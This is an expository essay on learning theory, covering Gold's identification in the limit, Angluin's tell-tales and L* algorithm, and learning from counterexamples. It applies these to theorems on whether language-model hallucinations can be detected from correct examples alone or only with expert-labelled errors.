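# Negative examples and expert labels in learning to detect errors

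## Correct examples, wrong examples and the task of checking

A program can learn to recognise errors from correct items alone, such as true sentences, valid proofs and right answers, or from a mix of correct items and wrong ones labelled as wrong. Learning theorists have studied the difference since the 1960s. It now also matters in practice to people who build language models, because the models' mistakes often look just like correct output, and a person or a program has to catch them.

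Someone who reads a million true sentences learns a great deal, but is never told that any sentence is false. If "The Danube flows through ten countries" is not among the million, the reader can't tell from its absence alone whether it is false or is one of the many true sentences that were left out. A single sentence labeled "false" gives the reader a kind of information that the million true sentences did not.

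### The terms, with homework as the example

A *positive example* is an item known to be correct, such as a long division printed in a textbook. A *negative example* is an item marked as incorrect, such as a division with a teacher's red cross on it. A division that the textbook leaves out is neither. An *expert label* is a mark of correct or incorrect from someone or something able to judge the item, such as a teacher or a program that checks formal proofs. A *near miss* is a negative example that is plausible and very close to a correct one, such as a division in which the pupil's only mistake was forgetting a carried digit.

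A *generator* is a system that produces statements, answers or proofs, like a pupil doing exercises. A *verifier* is a system that accepts or rejects that output, like the person who marks the pupil's work. A verifier that looks for a language model's hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, is usually called a *detector*.

Verifiers can fail in two ways, so there are two virtues to ask of them. *Soundness* means never accepting something incorrect: the marker never ticks a wrong sum. *Completeness* means accepting what is correct, wholly or to a stated degree. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the degree into the definition, so that a marker who ticks 95 out of 100 right sums is 0.95-complete. (Logicians use the same two words for systems of proof, where soundness means that everything provable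 is true. The meanings are related but should not be confused.)

Soundness (accepting no wrong answers) and completeness (rejecting no right ones) are of little use alone, since a marker can achieve the first by crossing out every sum and the second by ticking every sum. The two kinds of error can also differ in how much harm they do. When a verifier guides a generator step by step, later steps build on any wrong step it accepts, while rejecting a right step often requires only another attempt. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) treat the two errors separately in *Verify to Amplify* for that reason.

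The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that the learner assumes contains the true one. An apprentice marker might assume that the teacher either ticks any sum with the right final number, or ticks a sum only if every line follows from the line before. *Sample complexity* is the number of examples the learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. For example, it could be the number of marked sums the apprentice must study to be 95% sure of agreeing with the teacher on 99 sums in 100.

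Negative examples are often scarcer than positive ones. Medical records list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely include confirmation that a patient does not have it, as Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) observe in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*. They also recall the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1984 remark that one can reasonably discuss how the features of elephants are distributed, but might prefer not to discuss the same for non-elephants.

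Language models are trained on the two kinds of data at different times. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no true-or-false labels, so its false sentences are mostly unmarked. According to Hamdan and Yuret's *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), negative examples first appear in the last phase of training. This phase includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements.

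### Why accepting everything always fits

The rule "every sum is right" makes no mistakes on a collection of correct sums, and adding more correct sums will never show that it is wrong. Ben-David and colleagues make the general point that if the hypothesis class contains the rule that accepts everything, that rule agrees with every possible sample of positive examples but errs on every item outside the true set.

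Children face a version of this problem when they learn words. *Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) describes a child who takes "dog" to mean any animal. People point at one dog after another and use the word, and each example fits the child's theory.

The same problem affects any rule that is too wide, not only the extreme case. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) gives an arithmetical example. The candidate sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the true set is the even numbers. The positive example 4 rules out the multiples of 3, and the positive example 10 rules out the multiples of 4. No positive example can rule out the multiples of 1, which are all the whole numbers, but a single negative example, "7 is not in the set", does.

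So correct examples eliminate rules that are too narrow and leave the ones that are too wide. A negative example or an assumption can eliminate those.

### What an assumption can do instead

In the arithmetical case, the learner can do without negative examples because it knows that the true set consists of the multiples of some number. It can always guess the smallest candidate set that contains the examples so far, which is the set of multiples of their greatest common divisor. If the true set is the even numbers, this guess is correct after 4 and 10 and doesn't change again. In general, the smallest member of the true set must eventually appear, and from then on the guess is correct. Karbasi and colleagues therefore make a mistake when they present this class as one on which detection is impossible without negative examples.

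The general strategy is to accept an item only if every rule consistent with the examples accepts it. This strategy is sound whenever the true rule is in the class of rules considered, but how complete it is depends on the class.

The cautious learner, which accepts an item only if every rule consistent with its sample accepts it, does badly on what one may call the *one-hole class*, where either every item is correct or all but one are. However many correct items it has seen, any unseen item could still be the incorrect one, or there may be none. The learner therefore accepts only the items already in its sample.

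A standard measure of how rich a class of rules is, the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible combination. With labelled examples of both kinds, a learner can reach any accuracy from a bounded number of examples exactly when the VC dimension is finite. With positive examples alone, it can do so exactly when the VC dimension is finite for a larger class, made up of all the sets formed by intersecting finitely many of the rules. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the known benchmark for learners that may output any rule, inside the class or not.

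The one-hole class has VC dimension 1, because its rules can label a single item either way but can never label two items both wrong. It is therefore about as easy to learn from labeled examples as a class can be. If there are infinitely many items, however, intersecting rules with holes in different places can produce any finite pattern of holes. The VC dimension of the intersections is then infinite, so no learner succeeds from a bounded number of positive examples alone.

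The class is artificial, but ordinary classes fail too. One example is the class of half-planes, where a half-plane is the set of points on one side of a straight line. If the correct points lie around a circle, a line can separate any one unseen point from all the seen ones, so every unseen point stays in doubt. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, describe the classical results as largely negative, with almost no interesting class learnable in the worst case.

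They get around this by giving the learner unlabelled items from a reference source along with the positive examples, and by assuming that whatever is very rare in the reference source is also rare in the real one. Formally, for every set *S* of items, the real probability of *S* is at most (1/σ) times the reference probability raised to the power 1/*q*, for known constants σ and *q*. Every class of finite VC dimension is then learnable without negative examples. The unlabelled items partly take their place, since they show what else there is to accept or reject.

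Vitányi and Chater assume instead that each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that a computer could calculate the probabilities. Under these conditions, a learner identifies the distribution exactly, with probability 1, after some finite number of positive examples. For example, if people often talk about cats and nobody ever calls one a dog, the absence of that statement becomes evidence that it is wrong. The result is less reassuring if the examples don't arrive that way. When somebody has selected the text, or it omits whole subjects, a statement may be missing for reasons other than being wrong.

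### An expert is not yet a negative example

In the one-hole class, a single negative example identifies the hole, but someone has to find that example. Valiant's 1984 model of learning gave the learner positive examples and let it ask whether any item it chose was correct. The learner then had to produce a rule that accepts nothing incorrect and misses only a small share of the correct items. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, prove that the one-hole class over infinitely many items is unlearnable even when the learner can ask such questions. The learner can ask only finitely many, the answer to all of them may be "correct", and the hole may still be among the items it never asked about.

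An expert who already knows where the errors are and points them out thus helps a learner much more than one who only answers questions, because answers help only as far as the learner knows what to ask.

### Three senses of "tractable"

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labelled errors make hallucination detection "tractable", meaning that some procedure eventually gets it right. They leave open how many negative examples and how much computation the procedure needs. These are separate questions, because a problem can be easy in one of these respects and infeasible in another.

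In the weakest sense, *possible in the limit*, the learner gives only right answers after some finite time, but it need not be able to detect when that time has come. Suppose an expert labels every item of an infinite one-hole class, in some order. The learner answers "no hole" until a cross appears, and from then on names the hole. It changes its answer at most once. But even after a billion ticks it cannot rule out a hole, because there is no limit on how long a cross may take to appear.

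The second sense is *possible from few examples*. Suppose the learner follows the same rule, but the labelled items now arrive at random from the same source as the items it will later be judged on. If the hole makes up a share ε or less of the items from that source, the learner's error is already within ε. If it makes up more, the chance of missing it in *m* draws is at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which falls to δ or below once *m* reaches (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the learner needs 300 examples, whether the class has a thousand items or infinitely many.

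Those 300 examples do not guarantee soundness. A kind of error that occurs once in 10,000 draws has a 97% chance of appearing in none of them, and the learner will then accept it. This matters a good deal if a generator keeps trying until something passes, though it may hardly matter for random items.

The third sense is *possible with little computation*, and finite automata show how much it can differ from the second. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string of letters, moves among a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. For a class of |*H*| rules, (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) labelled examples are enough; Balcan and colleagues prove the version for verifiers in their 2025 paper. With two letters and 100 states there are at most 100^200 × 2^100 automata. The natural logarithm of that number is about 990, so roughly 100,000 labelled strings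 are enough for the same 1% error and 95% confidence.

The strings contain the information, but extracting it is hard. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled strings is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Gold proved this in 1978, according to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021). The problem remains hard even if the learner can express its answer in some other form. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) recounts that Kearns and Valiant showed that learning automata from labelled examples is harder than breaking RSA, a widely used cipher.

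A more helpful teacher can reduce the computation needed to learn. In Dana Angluin's L* method of 1987, the learner asks the teacher two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether the learner's whole proposed automaton is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails. With those answers, the method finds the smallest automaton for the language in polynomial time, but the second kind of question is demanding for any human expert.

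The cases below don't all concern the same sense. Gold's theorem on identifying languages, and the hallucination results built on it, are about what can be learned in the limit, with no bound on examples or computing time. The theorems on learned verifiers are mainly about how many examples are needed. Experiments with real language models don't fit neatly into any of the three senses, because they measure how much a particular set of labels improves a particular model's accuracy with a fixed amount of training.

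## Identifying a language: Gold's problem with and without labels

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of language learning, partly with children in mind. In this model, a *language* is any set of strings, which can be English sentences, true statements or numbers. A teacher picks one language from a list that the learner also knows. The list may be infinite, but a computer must be able to determine whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. The teacher then presents examples one at a time, forever, and the learner guesses a language after each one.

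Gold considered two kinds of stream. A *text* contains only strings from the hidden language, and each of them appears at least once, in any order and with any repetitions. An *informant* presents every possible string, labeled by whether it belongs to the language. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, its guess is right and never changes. It must do this for every language on the list and every permitted order of examples.

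The teacher never confirms a guess. In *Language Identification in the Limit*, Shafer (2021) compares this to science, where an observation can contradict a hypothesis but nothing can prove it correct.

### One missing number

The one-hole class is a simple list for Gold's game. It contains the set N of all whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and, for each number *m*, the set N without *m*.

If N were not on the list, the learner would know that exactly one number is missing, and a text would be enough. Shafer's learner guesses that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. If 5 is missing, the numbers 1 to 4 all appear eventually, and from then on the guess is right.

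Putting N back on the list makes the problem unsolvable. If the teacher presents 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, a learner using Shafer's rule guesses that 2 is missing, then 3, then 4, and never settles on N. A learner that always guesses N is wrong whenever a number is missing. The teacher can defeat any other rule too.

The teacher holds back 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this went on forever, the stream would be a text for N without 1, so a successful learner must eventually guess that 1 is missing. As soon as it does, the teacher shows 1 and starts holding back the smallest number not yet shown. The learner must eventually guess that this number is missing too, and the teacher again shows it and holds back another.

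If at some stage the learner never guesses the language without the withheld number, the teacher never shows that number, and the learner has failed on that language. If the learner makes the guess every time, every number eventually appears, so the stream is a text for N. The learner has then guessed a language other than N infinitely often. The argument holds however much memory or computing power the learner has.

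Gold's best-known theorem, which follows from the same trick, is that no learner can identify a list of languages from text if the list contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The teacher repeats one string of the infinite language until the learner guesses the language consisting of that string alone, then adds a second string and repeats the two, and so on. The regular languages, which are those that finite automata recognise, form such a list.

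With an informant, the learner no longer has to infer anything from a number's absence, so the teacher can't exploit that absence. The learner can guess N until a label shows that a number is missing from the language, so it changes its guess at most once, as in the previous section.

### Labels are enough for any list

Gold proved that an informant suffices for every list. The learner guesses the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Suppose the hidden language first appears at position *k*. Each of the *k* − 1 languages before it differs from it on at least one string, and when that string arrives, its label rules the earlier language out. No label ever contradicts the hidden language, so after finitely many examples the learner settles on it, having changed its guess at most *k* − 1 times.

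This proof is so general that the question of what can be learned from an informant becomes trivial unless one also cares about efficiency. For this reason, the survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) largely leaves informants out.

The same rule can fail with a text, because correct examples never rule out a language that is too wide. If N comes first on the list, the learner guesses N forever. Moving N behind all the languages with a hole would help, but there are infinitely many of those, so any position on the list comes before some of them.

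### When correct examples suffice

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages a learner can identify from text. Every language *L* on the list must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of strings from *L* such that no other language on the list both contains the whole set and lies entirely inside *L*. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess *L* without the risk that the true language is a smaller one inside it. A learner that is a computer program also needs a procedure that generates the strings of each tell-tale, although the procedure need not indicate when it has produced them all.

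In the one-hole class, N has no tell-tale. Every finite set of numbers leaves out some number *m*, so N without *m* contains the whole set and is a proper subset of N. The languages with a hole cause no difficulty, because none of them is a proper subset of another.

Tell-tales are enough because a learner can succeed by guessing the first language on the list that contains every string seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. The hidden language eventually meets both conditions. An earlier language that lacks a string of the hidden language stops being a candidate once that string appears. If an earlier language contains the hidden language and more, its tell-tale can never appear in full, because the tell-tale would then lie in the hidden language, a smaller language on the list, which the definition forbids.

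Tell-tales are also necessary. If a learner can identify *L*, there must be some finite sequence of strings from *L* after which no further strings from *L* change its guess. Otherwise the teacher could present every string in *L* in an order that kept the learner changing its guess forever. If a smaller language on the list contained every string in that sequence, the teacher could present the sequence and then continue with strings from the smaller language only, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing *L*. So the strings in the sequence form a tell-tale.

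The multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on pass Angluin's test. The tell-tale for the multiples of *i* is the single number *i*, because any language on the list that contains *i* consists of the multiples of some divisor of *i*, and so includes every multiple of *i*. The rule from the previous section therefore works: guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen. In Shafer's example the teacher presents 6, 18, 60, 14 and 1002. The rule guesses the multiples of 6 three times, and the multiples of 2 from then on. Each change at least halves the divisor, so a learner whose first number is *n* changes its guess at most log₂ *n* times.

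Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucination detection is possible for exactly the identifiable lists. This list is identifiable, so their theorem and Angluin's together imply that it has a detector. The June 2025 version of their paper wrongly concludes from the same two theorems that it has none.

The slip probably comes from a correct point they make later in the paper, that a learner can't find the answer just by crossing out languages that conflict with the examples. It also has to pick the smallest language left, as the divisor rule does. The mistake doesn't affect their theorems, which the one-hole class would have illustrated correctly.

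Positive examples also suffice for some richer lists, but small changes can make them insufficient. Angluin studied patterns such as 0*x*1*x*, which produces strings by replacing both copies of *x* with the same non-empty string. Replacing *x* with 1 gives 0111, and replacing it with 00 gives 000100. A text is enough to identify the language of any such pattern. If *x* may also be empty, a text is no longer enough for alphabets of certain sizes. Lange and colleagues report that this question stayed open for many years before Daniel Reidenbach settled it.

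A single unmarked error can also make identification impossible. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take the one-hole class without N, which Shafer's rule identifies, and allow the text to contain one wrong number. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... is then a valid text for every language in the class, so no learner can tell them apart.

They also replace the text with a signal weaker than a label. The learner sees pairs of items and knows that exactly one item in each pair belongs to the language, but not which one. In the one-hole class, every such pair includes the missing number, so two different pairs are enough to reveal it. Even if finitely many pairs are false, a learner can succeed by counting how many pairs each number is absent from. For other classes, the pairs can be less informative than positive examples. If the class consists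 of two infinite languages with no items in common, one positive example identifies the language, but every pair may fit both.

### A teacher for automata

None of this limits how long the learner may take. If the list consists of the automata with two letters and 100 states, a learner that guesses the first one that agrees with the labels could have to go through something like 10^430 of them. Requiring a quick answer at each step changes little. Lange and colleagues show that any successful learner can be converted into one that takes only polynomial time per guess. The converted learner repeats an old guess while the slow calculation continues, so it reaches the right answer later.

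Gold's 1978 hardness result applies to a learner that must learn from whatever labelled strings it is given. Angluin's L*, introduced in the previous section, avoids this difficulty by choosing which strings to ask about and getting a counterexample to each wrong proposal.

If two strings lead an automaton to the same state, adding the same ending to both must give the same verdict. L* therefore keeps a collection of beginnings known to lead to different states and a collection of endings that tell them apart. It extends each beginning by each letter and asks the teacher enough questions to see which known beginning the new string behaves like. If the new string behaves like none of them, it leads to a new state, and L* adds it to the beginnings. Once every extension matches a known beginning, L* has a complete automaton to propose.

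The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* works through an example with four states. The language consists of all strings of a's and b's in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so it includes bbb but not bbbb.

The learner starts with only the empty beginning and the empty ending. The empty string, a and b are all outside the language, so the learner cannot yet tell them apart and proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The teacher replies with the counterexample bbb, which is in the language.

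The learner now looks for the error in its proposed automaton. There, reading b leads back to the start, so b and the empty string should behave alike. But adding the ending bb to each gives bbb, which is in the language, and bb, which is not. So b must lead to a second state, and the learner adds bb to the endings it tests.

With two states the proposal still rejects everything, and the teacher can give bbb as the counterexample again. This time the mistake is that the automaton treats bb like the empty string. Adding b to each gives bbb and b, which have different labels, so bb leads to a third state. When the learner extends bb by another b, it finds that the result belongs to the language, unlike any of its three beginnings. That is the fourth state, and it did not take a new counterexample to find it. The answers now look like this:

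| Beginning | Nothing added | b added | bb added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| bb | no | yes | no |
| bbb | yes | no | no |

All four rows differ. The string bbbb has the same row as the empty string, so reading a b in the fourth state leads back to the start, while reading an a never changes the state. The learner proposes this automaton, and it is correct.

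If the smallest automaton for the language has *m* states, the alphabet has *s* letters and the longest counterexample has *n* letters, L* needs at most *m* proposals and about *m*²(1 + *s*) + *m* log₂ *n* questions about single strings. With 100 states, two letters and counterexamples of up to 1,000 letters, that is at most 100 proposals and about 31,000 questions. The previous section estimated that about 100,000 random labelled strings contain enough information to get within 1% of the right answer, so L* needs about a third as many labels. The bigger saving is in computation, because the learner asks for the labels that show it how to build the automaton.

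An expert who can judge individual strings, but can't find an error in a proposed 100-state automaton, could label a random sample of strings and compare the labels with the automaton's output. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none among 300 strings, one can be 95% confident that this particular proposal errs on at most 1% of strings from the same source, but the learner no longer has a guarantee that it is exactly correct.

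The teacher's choice of counterexample can also matter. Ibarra and Jiang, in *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, show that a learner can identify regular languages in polynomial time if the teacher always gives the counterexample that comes first in dictionary order. Always giving the shortest one brings no such benefit.

### Counterexamples instead of labels

An informant labels every string, though most of the labels may not help the learner. Sanjay Jain and Efim Kinber have studied a more selective arrangement, starting with *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*. The learner reads an ordinary text, and whenever its guess includes strings outside the hidden language, the teacher gives it one of them.

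On the one-hole class this works as well as an informant. The learner first guesses N. If a number is missing, that number is the only possible counterexample, so receiving it identifies the language. The teacher could also say only that the guess includes something wrong, without naming the number. The learner then knows that the answer is not N and can use Shafer's rule, guessing that the smallest unseen number is the missing one. This eventually finds the right number, though the learner may change its guess many times first.

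Counterexamples are enough to identify a language from any list that meets Gold's conditions, by nearly the same proof as for informants. The learner guesses the first language that contains the whole text so far and none of the counterexamples. If an earlier language lacks one of the hidden language's strings, the learner rejects it once that string appears in the text. If it contains all of those strings and others besides, the learner rejects it after guessing it and receiving a counterexample. The teacher has to check every guess, but the learner needs at most *k* − 1 negative examples to identify the language at position *k*, whereas an informant may present infinitely many.

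Outside Gold's conditions, a text with counterexamples does not always make up for the missing labels. Jain and Kinber show this for some classes of languages whose strings a program can list, even though no program can decide whether a given string belongs to the language.

A counterexample may also be absurdly long, and it is not obvious that a real teacher could find it. Jain and Kinber (2005), in *On Learning Languages from Positive Data and a Limited Number of Short Counterexamples*, therefore consider a teacher who reports an error only if it is no longer than the longest string the learner has seen. (For the one-hole class, size takes the place of length: the teacher names the missing number once a larger one has appeared.)

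If the learner may ask only a fixed number of times whether a guess contains a short error, the answers add nothing to what it could learn from the text alone. Each question concerns finitely many strings, and those that belong to the language will eventually appear in the text. The learner can therefore treat any string that hasn't appeared yet as an error and correct itself if the string appears.

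The results differ if the learner may check every guess and only the "no" answers count towards its limit. For some classes, a single short counterexample then helps the learner more than any fixed number of counterexamples of unrestricted length, which Jain and Kinber call surprising. This may be partly because a reply of "no short error" doesn't count towards the limit, but the learner can still infer from it that the guess contains no error up to a certain length.

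They also measure how much a counterexample helps compared with a bare "no". If a learner succeeds with at most *n* short counterexamples, each the smallest available, another can succeed with at most 2*n* − 1 bare "no" answers, and for some classes 2*n* − 2 are too few. When *n* = 1, both limits are 1, as in the one-hole class, where one "no" was enough. The learner that receives only "no" may still take much longer to settle on an answer.

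## Detecting whether a language model hallucinates

Karbasi and colleagues adapt Gold's game to language models. The strings become statements, and each language on the list becomes the set of all statements true in one possible world. The hidden language *K* is the set of all statements true in the actual world. The set *G* contains every statement the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if *G* contains at least one statement outside *K*.

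As in Gold's game, the teacher presents a text, which here consists of the true statements. At each step, the detector may choose finitely many statements and ask whether the model can produce each one. It then answers "hallucinates" or "no hallucination". As before, its answers must all be right after some finite time, but this must now also hold for every set *G*, whether or not *G* is on the list.

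The answer concerns the model as a whole. A model hallucinates if it can produce even one false statement among infinitely many true ones, while a model that can produce only "2 + 2 = 4" does not hallucinate. Karbasi and colleagues prove that answering this yes-or-no question from true statements alone is no easier than naming *K*. Detection is possible for exactly the lists on which identification is possible.

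### From an identifier to a detector

Suppose some method identifies the hidden language from true statements. The detector runs this method and treats the method's current guess as *K*. It also puts all possible statements, true and false, in a fixed order. At step *t*, it searches the first *t* of them for one that is in *G* but not in the current guess. If it finds one, it answers "hallucinates", and otherwise "no hallucination".

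After some step the guess is *K* and stays *K*. If *G* lies inside *K*, the search finds nothing from then on, and the detector keeps giving the right answer. If *G* contains false statements, let *n* be the position of the first one in the fixed order. Once the guess has settled and *t* has reached *n*, every search finds that statement. The search has to widen step by step because *G* may be infinite and the detector can check only finitely many statements per step.

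The detector can make both kinds of mistake before its answer settles. Suppose the candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Let *K* be the even numbers and *G* the multiples of 4, so the model never errs. If the teacher presents 12 five times, the greatest-common-divisor rule guesses the multiples of 12. At step 4 the detector wrongly flags the model because 4 is in *G* but is not a multiple of 12. If the teacher then presents 2, the guess changes to the even numbers and the detector stops flagging the model.

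### From a detector to an identifier

The converse is less obvious, because a detector only gives yes-or-no answers and the learner has to name a language. Karbasi and colleagues run the detector on each candidate language as if it were a language model. When the detector queries whether this "model" can produce a statement, the learner checks whether the statement belongs to the candidate language, which the problem's rules allow.

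At step *t*, the learner takes the first *t* languages on the list and drops those that lack a statement the teacher has presented. It runs the detector on each of the rest and guesses the first language in which the detector finds no hallucinations.

Let *K* first appear at position *z*. Some of the *z* − 1 languages before it lack a true statement. The teacher eventually presents that statement, and the learner permanently drops the language. The others contain all of *K* and something more, so no true statement can contradict them, and a learner that only checked consistency could never rule them out. But such a language, taken as a model, hallucinates. Because the detector is reading a genuine stream of statements from *K*, it must eventually answer "hallucinates" for that language and never change its answer.

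*K* passes both checks, because it contains every statement the teacher presents and the detector must eventually report no hallucination for a model whose outputs are exactly the true statements. Only finitely many languages come before *K*, so after some step all these answers stop changing, and from then on the learner guesses position *z*.

The consistency check tests whether a candidate language contains *K*, and the detector tests whether *K* contains the candidate, so only *K* passes both. The learner takes the first language on the list that passes both tests, because the list may be infinite and there may be no step by which the detector has reached its final answer on every language.

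The conversion itself takes little computation. Updating the consistency check at step *t* takes 2*t* − 1 new membership questions. The learner uses *t* of them to compare the latest statement with each language, and *t* − 1 to compare the earlier statements with the newly added language. It also needs to run the detector *t* times. These counts don't limit how many steps pass before the guess is right.

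Angluin's tell-tale condition therefore also determines for which classes detection from true statements is possible, and the one-hole class does not satisfy it. The teacher's strategy from the previous section also works directly on a detector if the model will produce anything, so that *G* is the set N of all whole numbers. The teacher withholds a number until the detector answers "hallucinates", then presents it and withholds another.

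### With every statement labelled

In the second version of the game, the teacher presents every statement, true or false, with the correct label. Detection is then possible for every list. The detector answers "no hallucination" until it finds that *G* contains a statement labeled "false", and answers "hallucinates" from then on. If *G* lies inside *K*, no such statement exists. Otherwise, *G* contains a false statement, and its label arrives after finitely many steps.

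Karbasi and colleagues' proof uses a slightly different rule, which doesn't work. Their detector compares every label with *G* and reports a hallucination at any mismatch, even if the mismatch is a true statement that the model can't produce. If *K* is the even numbers and *G* is the multiples of 4, the model never errs, but the label "true" on 2 would make the detector report a hallucination. The theorem still holds, because the detector can ignore the labels that say "true".

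That repair also shows how little the detector learns. It only looks up the model's possible outputs in a growing table of known errors. It doesn't use the true statements or the list of candidate languages, so it works for any set *K*, including one that is on no list. If experts have marked "7 is even", "9 is even" and "11 is even" as false, the table contains no information about "13 is even".

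*Learning from Informants* (2018) describes nearly the same procedure for identifying any set that lacks only finitely many numbers. The procedure guesses that the set contains every number except the negative examples seen so far. In that case, the table of negative examples is complete after finitely many steps. When infinitely many statements are false, the table is never complete, but the detector needs only one entry that is also in *G*.

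The detector answers "hallucinates" only when it has proof, namely a false statement that the model can produce. Otherwise it answers "no hallucination" by default, and no number of labels can confirm that answer.

Suppose that *G* is N, *K* is N without 1,000,000, and the labels arrive in numerical order. The detector is wrong for 999,999 steps.

A better detector could not avoid this kind of delay, because in the one-hole class, a "true" label on one number doesn't help it judge the next. On other lists, a detector can learn about many statements from a few labels.

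Labels generalise when the candidates for *K* are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. If *K* is the even numbers, the label "false" on 1 rules out the multiples of 1, and the label "true" on 2 rules out the multiples of 3 and every later candidate. These two labels identify *K*, so a detector can check the model's outputs without further labels. If the model's only false output is 1,000,001, this detector can find it at step 2 by querying *G* enough times, whereas the detector in the proof can't find it until label number 1,000,001. Trained detectors also depend on regularities of this sort to judge statements that nobody has labelled, but the theorem doesn't establish that such regularities exist.

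### When only the errors are marked

The detector does not use the true statements, so it would work equally well on a stream of only false ones, provided that every false statement appears. Identifying *K* from such a stream can still be impossible, so detection and identification are equivalent when learning from true statements but not from false ones. The conversion from detector to identifier fails because comparing a candidate with known errors tests only whether the candidate lies inside *K*, which the detector already tests, and does not rule out candidates that are too small.

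*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner that receives strings from a target language and, under a different label, strings from a harmful language that may overlap with it. The learner must identify the safe language, which is the target language without the harmful strings. The paper proves that this is impossible for some lists.

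In the construction, the target is the set of all integers. The harmful numbers are 0, 2, 4 and so on, together with either the negative numbers down to some limit or all the negative numbers. The adversary waits until the learner guesses that −1 and everything below it is safe, then marks −1 as harmful. It then does the same with −2, −3 and so on. If the learner stops making these guesses, the adversary stops marking numbers, and the learner has missed the right answer. Otherwise, every negative number is harmful and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

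Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the learner not seeing all the negative examples, and conclude that a subset of them adds no power. The construction doesn't support that explanation, because every number outside the safe language eventually receives the harmful label. The learner instead lacks any number it can rely on as safe, since a number from the target may receive the harmful label later. A subset of the negative examples can also be very useful, as the single counterexample in the one-hole class shows. The table of known errors would be enough to determine whether a given model can produce any of these harmful numbers.

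A missing expert label causes a different problem. If the experts never label the only false statement the model can produce, the detector answers "no hallucination" forever.

### Are negative examples necessary?

Karbasi and colleagues call negative examples "fundamentally necessary for automated hallucination detection to succeed". If they mean a guarantee that covers every countable list, their first theorem supports them to the extent that it shows true statements alone are not enough. But the claim is wrong if it is about each particular list, because the same theorem shows that every identifiable list has a detector that uses only true statements.

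Some of those lists contain a wide range of languages. *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful* (Shinohara, 1990) studies languages defined by the axioms of a kind of logic program. Under a restriction on string length, these programs can define any context-sensitive language, a much larger family than the regular languages. The paper shows that positive examples suffice if the programs have at most *n* axioms, for a fixed *n*.

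Limiting the number of axioms makes identification possible without negative examples. Without the limit, the list would include all finite languages and many infinite ones, and Gold's theorem would rule this out. So a detector could work without labelled errors if the truths in question followed from a known number of axioms. This condition is more plausible for a small formal system than for everything a chatbot might assert.

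The pattern languages of the previous section can be identified in the limit from positive examples, as long as no variable may be empty. But *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) recounts a result showing that even the easier task of producing new correct strings can require exponentially many examples.

Extra information about true statements can also replace negative examples. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) attach a colour to every beginning of every string, much as comments accompany a program. Each language has its own colouring, which the learner knows. For an alphabet of *k* letters, *k* + 1 colours are enough to make any countable list of languages identifiable from positive examples. The colourings are chosen so that, whenever one language lies strictly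 inside another, some string in the smaller one has different colours under the two. A coloured example from the smaller language can therefore rule out the larger one, which an uncoloured example cannot do. Using this identifier in the detector described earlier makes it possible to detect hallucinations for any such list without negative examples.

Two colours are enough for the one-hole class. Examples from N are coloured red, and examples from a language with a hole are coloured blue. A learner that sees red answers N, and one that sees blue guesses that the missing number is the smallest it hasn't seen. The colours are another form of expert knowledge, because whoever applied them already knew whether anything was false. Charikar and colleagues prove that suitable colourings exist, but not that real comments or written-out reasoning have the same property.

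Another approach is to check whether an answer is supported instead of whether it is true. Karpowicz (2025) draws this distinction in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, where an answer has support if it stays within what a given body of evidence entails. Checking support requires the answer and the evidence but no labelled errors, and Karpowicz proves under what conditions a computer can do it. However, a supported answer may be false if the evidence is false, and a correct answer may lack support.

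### How much the idealisations matter

The model assumes that every statement is either true or false, that there are no prompts, that the data contain no mistakes, and that the detector has unlimited time and computing power. Karbasi and colleagues defend these simplifications by arguing that they strengthen the impossibility result. If detection fails with clean data and unlimited computation, it won't succeed with noisy data and limited computation. The argument about prompts is similar, since a model without prompts is a special case of one with them.

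The defence is sound for these simplifications, but it does not extend to the theorem about labelled examples. That theorem shows that detection is possible with this help, and its conclusion may fail without it.

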